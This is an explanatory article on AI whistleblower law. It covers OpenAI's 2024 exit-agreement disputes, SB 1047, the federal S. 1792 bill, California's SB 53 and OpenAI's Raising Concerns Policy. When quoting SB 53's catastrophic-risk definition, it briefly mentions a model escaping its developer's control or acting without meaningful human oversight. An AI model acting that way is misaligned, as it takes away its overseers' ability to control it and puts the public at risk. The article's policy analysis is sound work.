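# OpenAI and AI whistleblower law: the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and California's SB 53

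## The OpenAI disputes of 2024 and the bills that followed

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) is a bill in the United States Senate that would bar employers from punishing people who report AI dangers or violations of law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced it on 15 May 2025. California already has provisions with a similar aim in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Both measures followed a series of disputes in 2024 over contracts that OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, had asked its staff to sign.

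A whistleblower is someone inside an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger to a person able to act on it, such as a manager, a regulator or a member of Congress. Retaliation is harm an employer does to someone for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion or threats. Whistleblower laws make certain reports "protected disclosures", for which retaliation is illegal. Employers have more freedom to act against people who make other kinds of report, and two kinds of contract strengthen their position. A confidentiality or non-disclosure agreement (NDA) bars the people who sign it from revealing company information. A non-disparagement agreement goes further and bars them from criticising the company at all, even using facts that are already public.

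### What the law covered before 2025

In 2024, the main protection for OpenAI's staff in California was section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an employer may not adopt or enforce a rule that stops employees from giving information to certain recipients or testifying before a public body that is investigating, and may not retaliate against those who do. These protections cover only an employee with "reasonable cause to believe" that what they report shows a breach of the law. The employee can be wrong about the violation, but there must be a law that the employee believes was violated.

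SB 53's sponsors argued in the same analysis that a safety hazard in an established industry will usually break some rule, so a report about it meets that condition. AI had few such rules, so an engineer who feared that a model could help someone build a biological weapon might have had no statute to cite. Section 1102.5 also covers only employees whose contracts fall under California law, a limit that the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes for the Labor Code in general.

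Other laws did not fill the gap. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", but only for government employees. Federal law protects private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, the best known being financial. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, though the paper cites New York as an exception. California's Silenced No More Act of 2022 overrode NDAs for workers who wanted to talk about discrimination and harassment, but not for those worried about an AI model.

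### May to August 2024

The first dispute concerned the documents that OpenAI gave departing employees. In mid-May 2024 the news site Vox reported that these employees had to accept a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, meaning shares or options they had already earned. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), they could lose stock options worth up to millions of dollars, and employees who signed could lose their equity if they later criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned earlier that year, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

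OpenAI retreated within days because of press coverage, not the law. Sam Altman, its chief executive, backed away from the threat to claw back equity, and the company sent former employees a memo releasing them from the clauses. Section 1102.5 would have fit Kokotajlo's situation poorly, since he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI in public and was not reporting a crime to an agency.

Kokotajlo then used that freedom to allege that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an OpenAI model on a few thousand users in India without the approval that OpenAI's internal safety rules required. Microsoft first denied this and then reversed itself, according to a letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, published by Senator Warren's office (2024). The allegation illustrates the legal problem because Kokotajlo described a breach of a company's own protocol.

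On 4 June thirteen current and former AI company employees, eleven of them from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

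1. To drop agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism by touching vested equity.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. To let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

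The fourth request, about going public, is the most contentious, and the signatories qualified it by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* carried OpenAI's response, which was polite and general and did not address this request. A spokesperson agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, said the company was proud of its safety record, and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new board-level safety committee.

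On 1 July, one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about a complaint against OpenAI's agreements. This time there was an existing law to cite, SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids companies to impede people from contacting the agency about possible securities violations. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, that the agreements were themselves confidential, and that employees had to waive the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported that they urged the SEC to investigate the earlier NDAs immediately and review OpenAI's efforts to put things right. According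 to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, it was unclear at the time whether the terms were still in force.

OpenAI told the Washington Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The statement, reprinted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, addressed the first allegation but not the consent requirement or the waived rewards.

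Senator Grassley's office had given the whistleblowers' letter to Reuters and Law360. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators. He asked Altman to say by 15 August whether OpenAI had rewritten its agreements, how many requests it had received since 2023 from employees wanting to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations it had faced. Grassley's 2025 press release on the bill mentions this letter but no reply.

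OpenAI had, however, just answered other senators. On 22 July, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four colleagues had written to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. According to the summary in Warren and Trahan's letter, Kwon wrote that OpenAI had voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees and had told staff so in May and July, and that its handbook allowed employees to report to any government agency. Warren and Trahan then asked which document would govern if the handbook and an employment agreement conflicted, a fair question because a handbook promise offers little reassurance to an employee whose signed contract says something different.

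### SB 1047's whistleblower section

Meanwhile, the California legislature was considering SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill that Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced in February 2024. It applied to developers of "covered models", which until 2027 meant chiefly models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The bill also had a section for whistleblowers, which grew a good deal between spring and August.

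| | Spring 2024, as committee analyses summarised it | Section 22607, as passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected reports | The developer is out of compliance with the bill | The same, or a model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even with no breach of any law |
| Recipients | Attorney General | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner |
| People | Employees | Employees and corporate officers, plus contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical-harm risk |
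| Internal channel | No mention | An anonymous process, with monthly updates to the person who reported |

The change in the first row mattered most. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person; and harms of similar gravity. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm could tell the state, even if it was not a covered model. The developer could not use employment terms to prevent the report, and if it punished the employee, the employee could ask a court for an injunction.

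The internal anonymous process would have had to accept a wider set of good-faith reports, covering violations of the bill's safety duties or any other law, misleading statements about the safety protocol, and failures to tell employees about known risks. Developers would have had to keep the reports and their responses for seven years and share them at least quarterly with officers and directors not implicated in the report. Contractors' employees would have had the same access to the process.

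Section 22607 met only some of the demands in the June letter. The National Law Review called it a notable step towards the signatories' concerns, which is right for reports to the state. But the section did not protect anyone who went to the press or to an independent expert body. It banned only terms that blocked disclosure to the two state offices, not non-disparagement agreements in general. It also did not mention former employees, although the May dispute had been about departing employees.

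Kokotajlo supported the bill. He told the news site CalMatters that, had it been in force, it would have prevented the 2022 test in India or led an employee to report it promptly. This is doubtful because section 22607 applied only to developers of "covered" models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the most advanced models in June 2024 used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to be covered, so the section very probably would not have applied to OpenAI in 2022.

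The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August. Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta then signed a statement supporting it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). OpenAI, Google and Meta themselves opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom objected to how the bill chose what to regulate. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes his complaint that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and applied stringent standards to even the basic functions of a large one. He also wanted rules based on empirical study of where AI was heading. None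 of these reasons concerned whistleblowers, but the veto ended the bill's whistleblower protections along with the rest. The veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) opens with a summary of the bill that covers the safeguards and the proposed Board of Frontier Models but omits section 22607, which contained those protections. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google also said little about them in their lengthy letters to lawmakers.

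### Did the disputes cause the bills?

The evidence that OpenAI's contracts led to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and California's SB 53 is much stronger for some steps in the sequence than for others.

SB 1047 had a whistleblower clause before the disputes became public, but the disputes seem to have led legislators to expand it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes a clause in the bill's 20 March version, about two months before Vox's report. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis for 18 June begins with three paragraphs from the Right to Warn letter and records Wiener's commitment to expand the whistleblower protections. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired that committee, said within weeks of the events that she had helped add them because industry insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive NDAs.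 The new wording, which covered risks "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law", addresses the signatories' complaint almost point for point.

The federal bill has the most direct connection to OpenAI. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave AI companies' restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as the reason for the bill. The release's only background item is Grassley's 2024 letter to Altman. Schatz, who had written to OpenAI ten days before Grassley did, is a cosponsor. In remarks his office published in June 2025, Grassley said AI whistleblowers had come to him wanting to expose things that were not right. But by his own account in the Altman letter, he had been campaigning against restrictive NDAs for over a decade, and the letter cites his complaints to federal agencies from 2014 and 2017. The OpenAI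 disputes gave him a reason to extend that campaign to AI companies. It is unclear whether he would have written an AI bill without them, but he has never presented the two as unrelated.

The evidence that the OpenAI disputes shaped SB 53 is thinner. Wiener wrote this bill too, and two of its three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047, so its whistleblower provisions evidently derive from that bill. In April 2025 the sponsors repeated the previous summer's arguments about broad NDAs and dangers that break no law. But they did not cite the exit agreements or the SEC complaint, and they named OpenAI only as one of several companies that already had an internal reporting process. By September the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for the Assembly floor, traced the bill to Newsom's veto and to the expert working group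 he convened after it. That group's June 2025 report observed that conduct may pose a clear risk and violate company policy without breaking any existing law, and suggested that lawmakers consider wider protection. Kokotajlo's story about India fits that description, but the floor analysis draws no connection to it. The documents show that the 2024 disputes helped shape SB 1047 and that SB 53 took up work SB 1047 had left unfinished, but a direct link between OpenAI's contracts and SB 53 is an inference.

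## Which warnings the federal bill and the California law protect

The federal bill and the California law both protect some employees who warn of a danger even if no law has been broken. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers warnings of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only a danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk".

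That last condition makes SB 53 much narrower. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

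S. 1792 has no such threshold. Its description of the danger matches the one in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read that phrase to require a catastrophe. But the bill would protect reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger, so the company's response matters as well as the danger.

| | S. 1792 (a bill) | SB 53 (in force) |
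|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Anyone in commerce who pays people for work | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Who is protected | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Covered employees |
| What they may report | Breaches of federal law connected with AI; failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the act's transparency rules |
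| To whom, outside the company | Regulators, law enforcement, the US Attorney General, members and committees of Congress | California's Attorney General, any "federal authority" |
| To whom, inside it | Supervisors, and colleagues with authority to act | Supervisors, and covered employees with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| Degree of belief | Reasonable belief | Reasonable cause to believe |
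| Main remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs | Damages, injunctions, legal fees, a state penalty of up to $10,000 |

S. 1792 would cover far more employers than SB 53 does. It would bind a hospital that uses a diagnostic model as well as the company that built it. SB 53 binds very few companies. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI.

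### Covered employees and everyone else

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected employees in general. The final act's new protection applies only to covered employees, who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments made this change, which weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

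How many people the California law leaves out depends on how courts read its definition of a covered employee. Critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) that leads to loss of property. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a broad reading would therefore cover anyone with a role in information security, while a narrow one might cover only the safety team, or just its members who work on catastrophic risks. An engineer outside that team would have to decide whether to report a concern without knowing which reading a court will adopt.

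SB 53's limit to "covered employees" matters less when a company has broken the act itself. The act expressly preserves section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, including the right of other employees to report violations. Section 1102.5 therefore still protects a salesperson who has reasonable cause to believe the company has violated SB 53 and tells a government agency or a manager.

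Frontier developers can breach SB 53 in many ways. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.

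This last duty changes the legal position of complaints about a company's own safety rules, such as Kokotajlo's about the 2022 test in India. If a large frontier developer ignored a similar rule in its published framework today, it would violate SB 53, and any of its employees could report the violation. This applies only if the company, which writes the framework, has included the rule in it.

S. 1792 would not protect a report merely because it discloses a breach of SB 53, since the bill's first category covers only violations of federal law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend adding state AI laws. Without that change, an employee who reports a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protection, unless the breach also involved a security lapse or a substantial danger.

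### Three invented cases

Suppose a safety tester at a frontier developer concludes that a new model would help an amateur make a nerve agent, and that the most likely attack would kill 40 people. She warns the FBI, and the company fires her. She is a covered employee and SB 53 lists this kind of danger, but the expected death toll falls short of its threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The law would protect her if she also had reasonable cause to expect 11 serious injuries. Otherwise, she would need to point to $1 billion in damage or a breach of the act, such as releasing the model without safeguards promised in the company's framework.

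Under S. 1792 she would not need to count victims, but if she went to the FBI the day she made the discovery, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond appropriately. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the "failure to appropriately respond" wording, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and would make employees establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. That somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill protects a person who "reasonably believes" that the conduct is a violation. The tester would need good grounds for thinking the response inadequate, not proof. But the bill does not define an appropriate response, and a company could claim that almost any gesture was one.

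The second case is a self-employed security contractor who finds that an outsider could steal the weights of the company's best model. S. 1792 fits his case very well because it protects independent contractors and counts any lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI as an "AI security vulnerability". He would not have to predict any deaths or wait for the company to respond badly. SB 53 would not protect him, because California's Labor Code covers employees, although the Institute for Law & AI thinks a full-time contractor on a long contract might persuade a court that he counts as one. SB 53 would be more likely to protect an employee who found the same flaw, particularly if the company was not following the security practices in its framework.

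Even S. 1792 would not protect some outside testers. Independent evaluation groups sometimes examine a model under a partnership agreement, without pay from the developer. Gitau and colleagues read the bill as giving a researcher at such a group no protection against the developer, because the developer is not the researcher's employer. They propose covering anyone a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

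In the third case, an employee takes a well-founded warning straight to a newspaper. Neither the federal bill nor the California law protects this, however grave or imminent the danger. Gitau and colleagues accept that a general right to go public would be new in the United States, and suggest protecting public disclosure only where official channels have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. Their proposal is close to the most contentious request in the Right to Warn letter, which neither Congress nor California has taken up.

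S. 1792 would protect disclosures to any member or committee of Congress. SB 53 refers only to a "federal authority", which the Institute for Law & AI warns may not include members of Congress. SB 53 might therefore not protect an OpenAI employee who wrote to Senator Grassley, the federal bill's author.

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to adopt or enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. The federal bill, S. 1792, instead provides that no contract can waive the employee's rights, including by requiring arbitration first. An employer could not use an NDA to defeat a claim under the bill, but it could leave the NDA in place, and employees who did not know their rights might stay silent. Gitau and colleagues suggest a ban on impeding reports, modelled on the SEC rule that the 2024 complaint cited.

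S. 1792 covers former employees and retaliation after employment ends. Cancelling a former employee's vested equity because they reported to a regulator would very probably count as retaliation. Neither the bill nor SB 53 would protect public criticism of the kind OpenAI's exit agreements targeted.

### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for a report, so the burden of proof can decide a case. SB 53 divides it into two steps:

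1. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. It need not have been the main reason.
2. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

S. 1792 has the same structure, which it borrows from a federal law protecting aviation workers.

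An engineer might report a danger to a federal agency in March and also copy confidential files to a personal laptop. If the company dismissed her in April, citing the copying, an email in which her manager complained about the report might be enough for the first step. The company would then need strong evidence on the second, such as evidence that it had dismissed other people who copied similar files but had never reported anything. If it had usually only warned them, it would probably lose.

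The same test would apply if she had spoken to a journalist as well as the agency. Her report to the agency would still be protected, but the company could argue that it dismissed her for the interview, a reason independent of the report.

Gitau and colleagues describe another California law, SB 497, under which courts presume retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, and they want Congress to copy it. Under S. 1792, that timing would only be ordinary evidence of retaliation. The employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the Secretary had not issued a final decision within 180 days.

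### What a successful claim is worth

An engineer might earn $500,000 a year, half in cash and half in equity, and spend a year out of work after an unlawful dismissal. That split is realistic, since Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which Anthropic's engineers earn a median of about $557,000, with 44 to 57% of it in equity.

If back pay covers only cash, the engineer has lost $250,000, and S. 1792 would give her $500,000 plus interest. If it also covers equity, the $500,000 becomes $1 million. The bill does not define back pay. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows for equity, but they note that courts have treated such losses as speculative and that one recently held, in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, that stock options are not wages. Under either reading, she could also seek reinstatement, compensation for other losses and her legal costs.

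In California, the Labor Commissioner can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, the figure that critics quote most. The Institute for Law & AI calls this meagre, and it is 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". SB 53's own penalties of up to $1 million apply to failures such as misleading statements and unreported incidents, not to retaliation.

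But the engineer could also sue, so comparing $10,000 with double back pay would be misleading. If she won, she could recover her losses as damages, here $250,000 or $500,000 depending on the equity, and the court could award her legal fees. The federal bill would therefore give her twice as much for lost pay, before interest. None of these sums would do much to deter a company with billions in revenue, which is why Gitau and colleagues propose a federal penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation.

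SB 53 may be more useful to someone who wants to keep her job. A covered employee can ask a court for an injunction while the case continues, and the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. When deciding on temporary relief, it must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in effect during an appeal, but the company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

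Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add injunctions to S. 1792, which has no injunction clause. The bill borrows its procedures from an aviation law that allows the Labor Department to order preliminary reinstatement, which partly fills that gap.

### The case for a narrower law

Critics of SB 53 object mainly to its threshold. The Institute for Law & AI argues that employees cannot easily calculate the harm from a new and uncertain risk, and that having to try may discourage them from reporting. New York, by contrast, protects warnings of significant harm to even one person. The institute also objects to the "single incident" condition, which could exclude a model that contributes to hundreds of deaths at different times and in different ways. The definition also excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, whatever their scale.

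The institute also objects that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. SB 53 does allow the Attorney General to pass reports on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and requires an anonymised annual summary from January 2027. An employee could take a serious personal risk to report such a danger, and the state might do no more than pass on or summarise the report.

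There are still reasons for a narrow law. The institute accepts that people who work on critical incidents are best placed to judge the risks, so limiting the protection to them should produce better-informed reports. Companies also have legitimate secrets, including security details that could help a thief, and every additional person with a right to disclose them adds some risk. Another aim, listed in SB 53's findings, is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. S. 1792 defines AI broadly and sets no minimum employer size, so it could turn many ordinary workplace disputes about software into federal cases.

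These arguments justify some limit on who may report and to whom, but they support the threshold of 50 casualties much less strongly. Both texts already protect only reports made to government bodies or people inside the company, which addresses most of the concern about secrets. A tester who expects 40 deaths is also no less well informed than one who expects 60.

### Where the federal proposals stand

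S. 1792 has made no visible progress as a separate bill. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, and in May 2026 BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, still listed that referral as the last action. The bill had seven sponsors by then, three Republicans and four Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R. 3460.

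Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, then tried to add whistleblower protections to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. They submitted Senate amendment 6115 on 24 June (Congressional Record, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections nearly identical to those in S. 1792. They also write that it improves on S. 1792 by covering contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

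The Senate ordered the amendment to "lie on the table", which left it available for later consideration, but did not reach it over the summer. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the House passed its own defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, while a Senate vote of 50 to 46 failed to bring the Senate's version to the floor. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still used the Senate committee's text, to which Grassley and Coons had proposed adding their amendment.

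Negotiators from the two chambers must next agree on a final bill. In September POGO said Congress was poised to start negotiations, and noted that the Senate might bring only its committee's text. In mid-October the House and Senate versions were still separate, so the negotiators could still add the whistleblower protections to the final bill.

The other federal proposal is *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a broad discussion draft published by Rep. Obernolte's office and dated 2 June 2026. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the draft, S. 1792 and the amendment all use a reasonable-belief standard, protect internal and external reports, and bar forced arbitration. The draft would be a real addition to current federal law but would add less to S. 1792, which they consider the strongest of the proposals.

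The draft would also freeze state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, but it is unsettled whether the freeze would cover SB 53's whistleblower protections or only developers' duties. Even a freeze on those duties alone would weaken the protections, because employees could no longer report breaches of rules that had ceased to apply, though covered employees would keep their right to warn of a catastrophic risk. If the freeze removed that right too, California employees would have to rely on section 1102.5, which requires them to name a law their employer had broken, and on whatever protection Congress had put in SB 53's place.

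## What the laws require of internal reporting channels, and what OpenAI provides

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to give some of their staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. The federal bill, S. 1792, would not require any reporting channel. OpenAI had an anonymous line before California passed its law, and its current policy accepts reports from more people, and about smaller harms, than SB 53 requires. But OpenAI promises people who raise safety concerns much less follow-up than the law requires.

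### What SB 53 asks of a company

California requires every frontier developer to tell its covered employees about their whistleblower rights in one of two ways. The developer can keep a notice on display in its workplaces, give new staff an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to remote staff. Or it can write to every covered employee at least once a year and make sure each one acknowledges the notice.

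SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to run an internal reporting channel. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only one such company, OpenAI. These developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. They must also give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken in response.

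At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. The institute considers this important because the board learns what worries employees and can check on the channel itself. If a report accuses a director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that director, though the law does not forbid it.

SB 53 does not define "reasonable". The institute points out that a company could have the channel run by its in-house lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or by an executive whom a report might accuse. The law also sets no confidentiality rules for the process and does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. The institute thinks companies will often be able to identify the reporter, especially if they open the channel only to covered employees. For example, if only six people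 have seen a test, an anonymous report that draws on it probably came from one of them.

The channel is also easier to qualify for than protection from retaliation. A covered employee can use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger or a breach, but she has a retaliation claim only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it. Suppose a tester hears that a colleague skipped a bioweapons evaluation, believes it and reports it without checking. The company must accept her report and send her monthly updates. But if the rumour was too weak to give her reasonable cause, and the company identifies her and dismisses her, section 1107.1 gives her no claim.

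The section may leave another gap for reports of dangers that break no law. It protects these reports when they are made internally to a supervisor or to "another covered employee" with authority to investigate, but it does not list the anonymous process as a recipient. If compliance staff run the process, a court might have to decide whether they are covered employees. It would probably find that they are, since reviewing reports of catastrophic risk is a way of addressing that risk, and the act requires courts to interpret it liberally. Employees who report a breach of law do not have this problem, because section 1102.5 protects reports to any colleague able to investigate.

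### What S. 1792 would add

S. 1792 protects the act of reporting but does not require a company to have a hotline, send updates or inform its board. Under the bill's text, a colleague who receives a report need not have authority to act on it, as long as the person reporting "reasonably believes" that the colleague does. A contractor who wrote to the wrong department would therefore keep his protection if the mistake was reasonable.

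The bill's ban on waivers and forced arbitration also covers any "policy form" or condition of employment, so a company could not use its reporting policy to remove protection from staff who bypass the internal reporting line.

Federal law does not always protect people who report only to their employer. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company staff who raise concerns, cites the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* ruling. The court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main federal law for financial whistleblowers, protects people from retaliation only if they have also reported to the SEC. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. A law protecting only reports to government would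 therefore miss most of these disputes, though the figure does not show that reporting internally is more dangerous, because it leaves out people who did so without trouble.

### OpenAI's line and its policy

OpenAI opened the Integrity Line in April 2024, the month before its exit agreements became public. According to OpenAI (2026), staff who would rather not approach a manager, HR, Compliance or Legal can report through it anonymously at any hour.

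In October 2024 OpenAI published its three-page *Raising Concerns Policy*, which AIWI calls the first such policy from a frontier AI company. It covered reports about AI safety only where someone had violated a law, a regulation or a company policy. OpenAI treated objections to a product launch or a research plan as disagreements about business decisions, and referred them to the teams responsible. People who gave their names might receive feedback "on a case-by-case basis", but the policy did not offer feedback to anonymous reporters.

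OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) replaced this text on 12 January 2026, eleven days after SB 53 took effect. The thirteen-page policy applies to employees, interns, agents, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company. Former employees appear only in an appendix for the European Union.

The new policy separates "Misconduct" from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct includes breaches of law or company policy, such as fraud, harassment and leaks. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society, and the person raising it does not have to estimate casualties. The examples include insufficient safeguards, gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and failures to comply with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for managing severe risks.

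A breach of an AI safety policy counts as misconduct only if it is intentional or also breaks the law. For example, a manager who deliberately skips a test that only company policy requires has committed misconduct. If the manager forgot the test, OpenAI would treat a report about it as a safety concern, which it handles quite differently.

When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and others before agreeing on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious.

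When someone raises a safety concern, the Compliance team consults subject-matter experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, the review can end. Otherwise, Compliance may take the matter to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

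Treating safety concerns differently is reasonable, because well-informed people often disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, and a compliance officer is badly placed to overrule them. But the review does little for an employee who thinks the right people, with all the information, have made a dangerous decision. AIWI found no appeal in the policy and no way for a dissatisfied employee to go directly to the board's safety committee.

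That employee can still go to the government. OpenAI tells staff they are "always free" to report to an outside authority and need not notify the company first. The policy names the California Attorney General's hotline as a place to report breaches of SB 53 or potentially catastrophic safety issues. It also lists Congress, so OpenAI has promised not to retaliate against an employee who writes to a senator, even though SB 53's phrase "federal authority" may not cover a senator.

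The outside authorities in the policy are all public bodies, so they do not include journalists or the independent groups that test AI models. The policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and OpenAI says its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported that the company dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called mishandling sensitive information, an account the researchers dispute.

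### An anonymous report over 90 days

Suppose a covered employee on a testing team learns that a new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. She has good evidence that the planned safeguards will not stop it, and she reports this anonymously through the Integrity Line.

| | SB 53 requires | OpenAI promises for misconduct | OpenAI promises for a safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Nothing yet | Acknowledgement, as a target, within two business days | No deadline |
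| Day 30 | First monthly update | An update, barring extenuating circumstances | No deadline |
| Day 90 | Third monthly update; officers and directors receive the report and response at least quarterly | Word when OpenAI resolves the matter | Word when the review ends |

Her report is a safety concern, so the last column applies. OpenAI could have sent her nothing by day 90 without breaking its published policy, but it would then have missed three updates that SB 53 requires. Compliance would have decided whether to send her report to the board's safety committee, whereas SB 53 entitles the directors to see it regardless.

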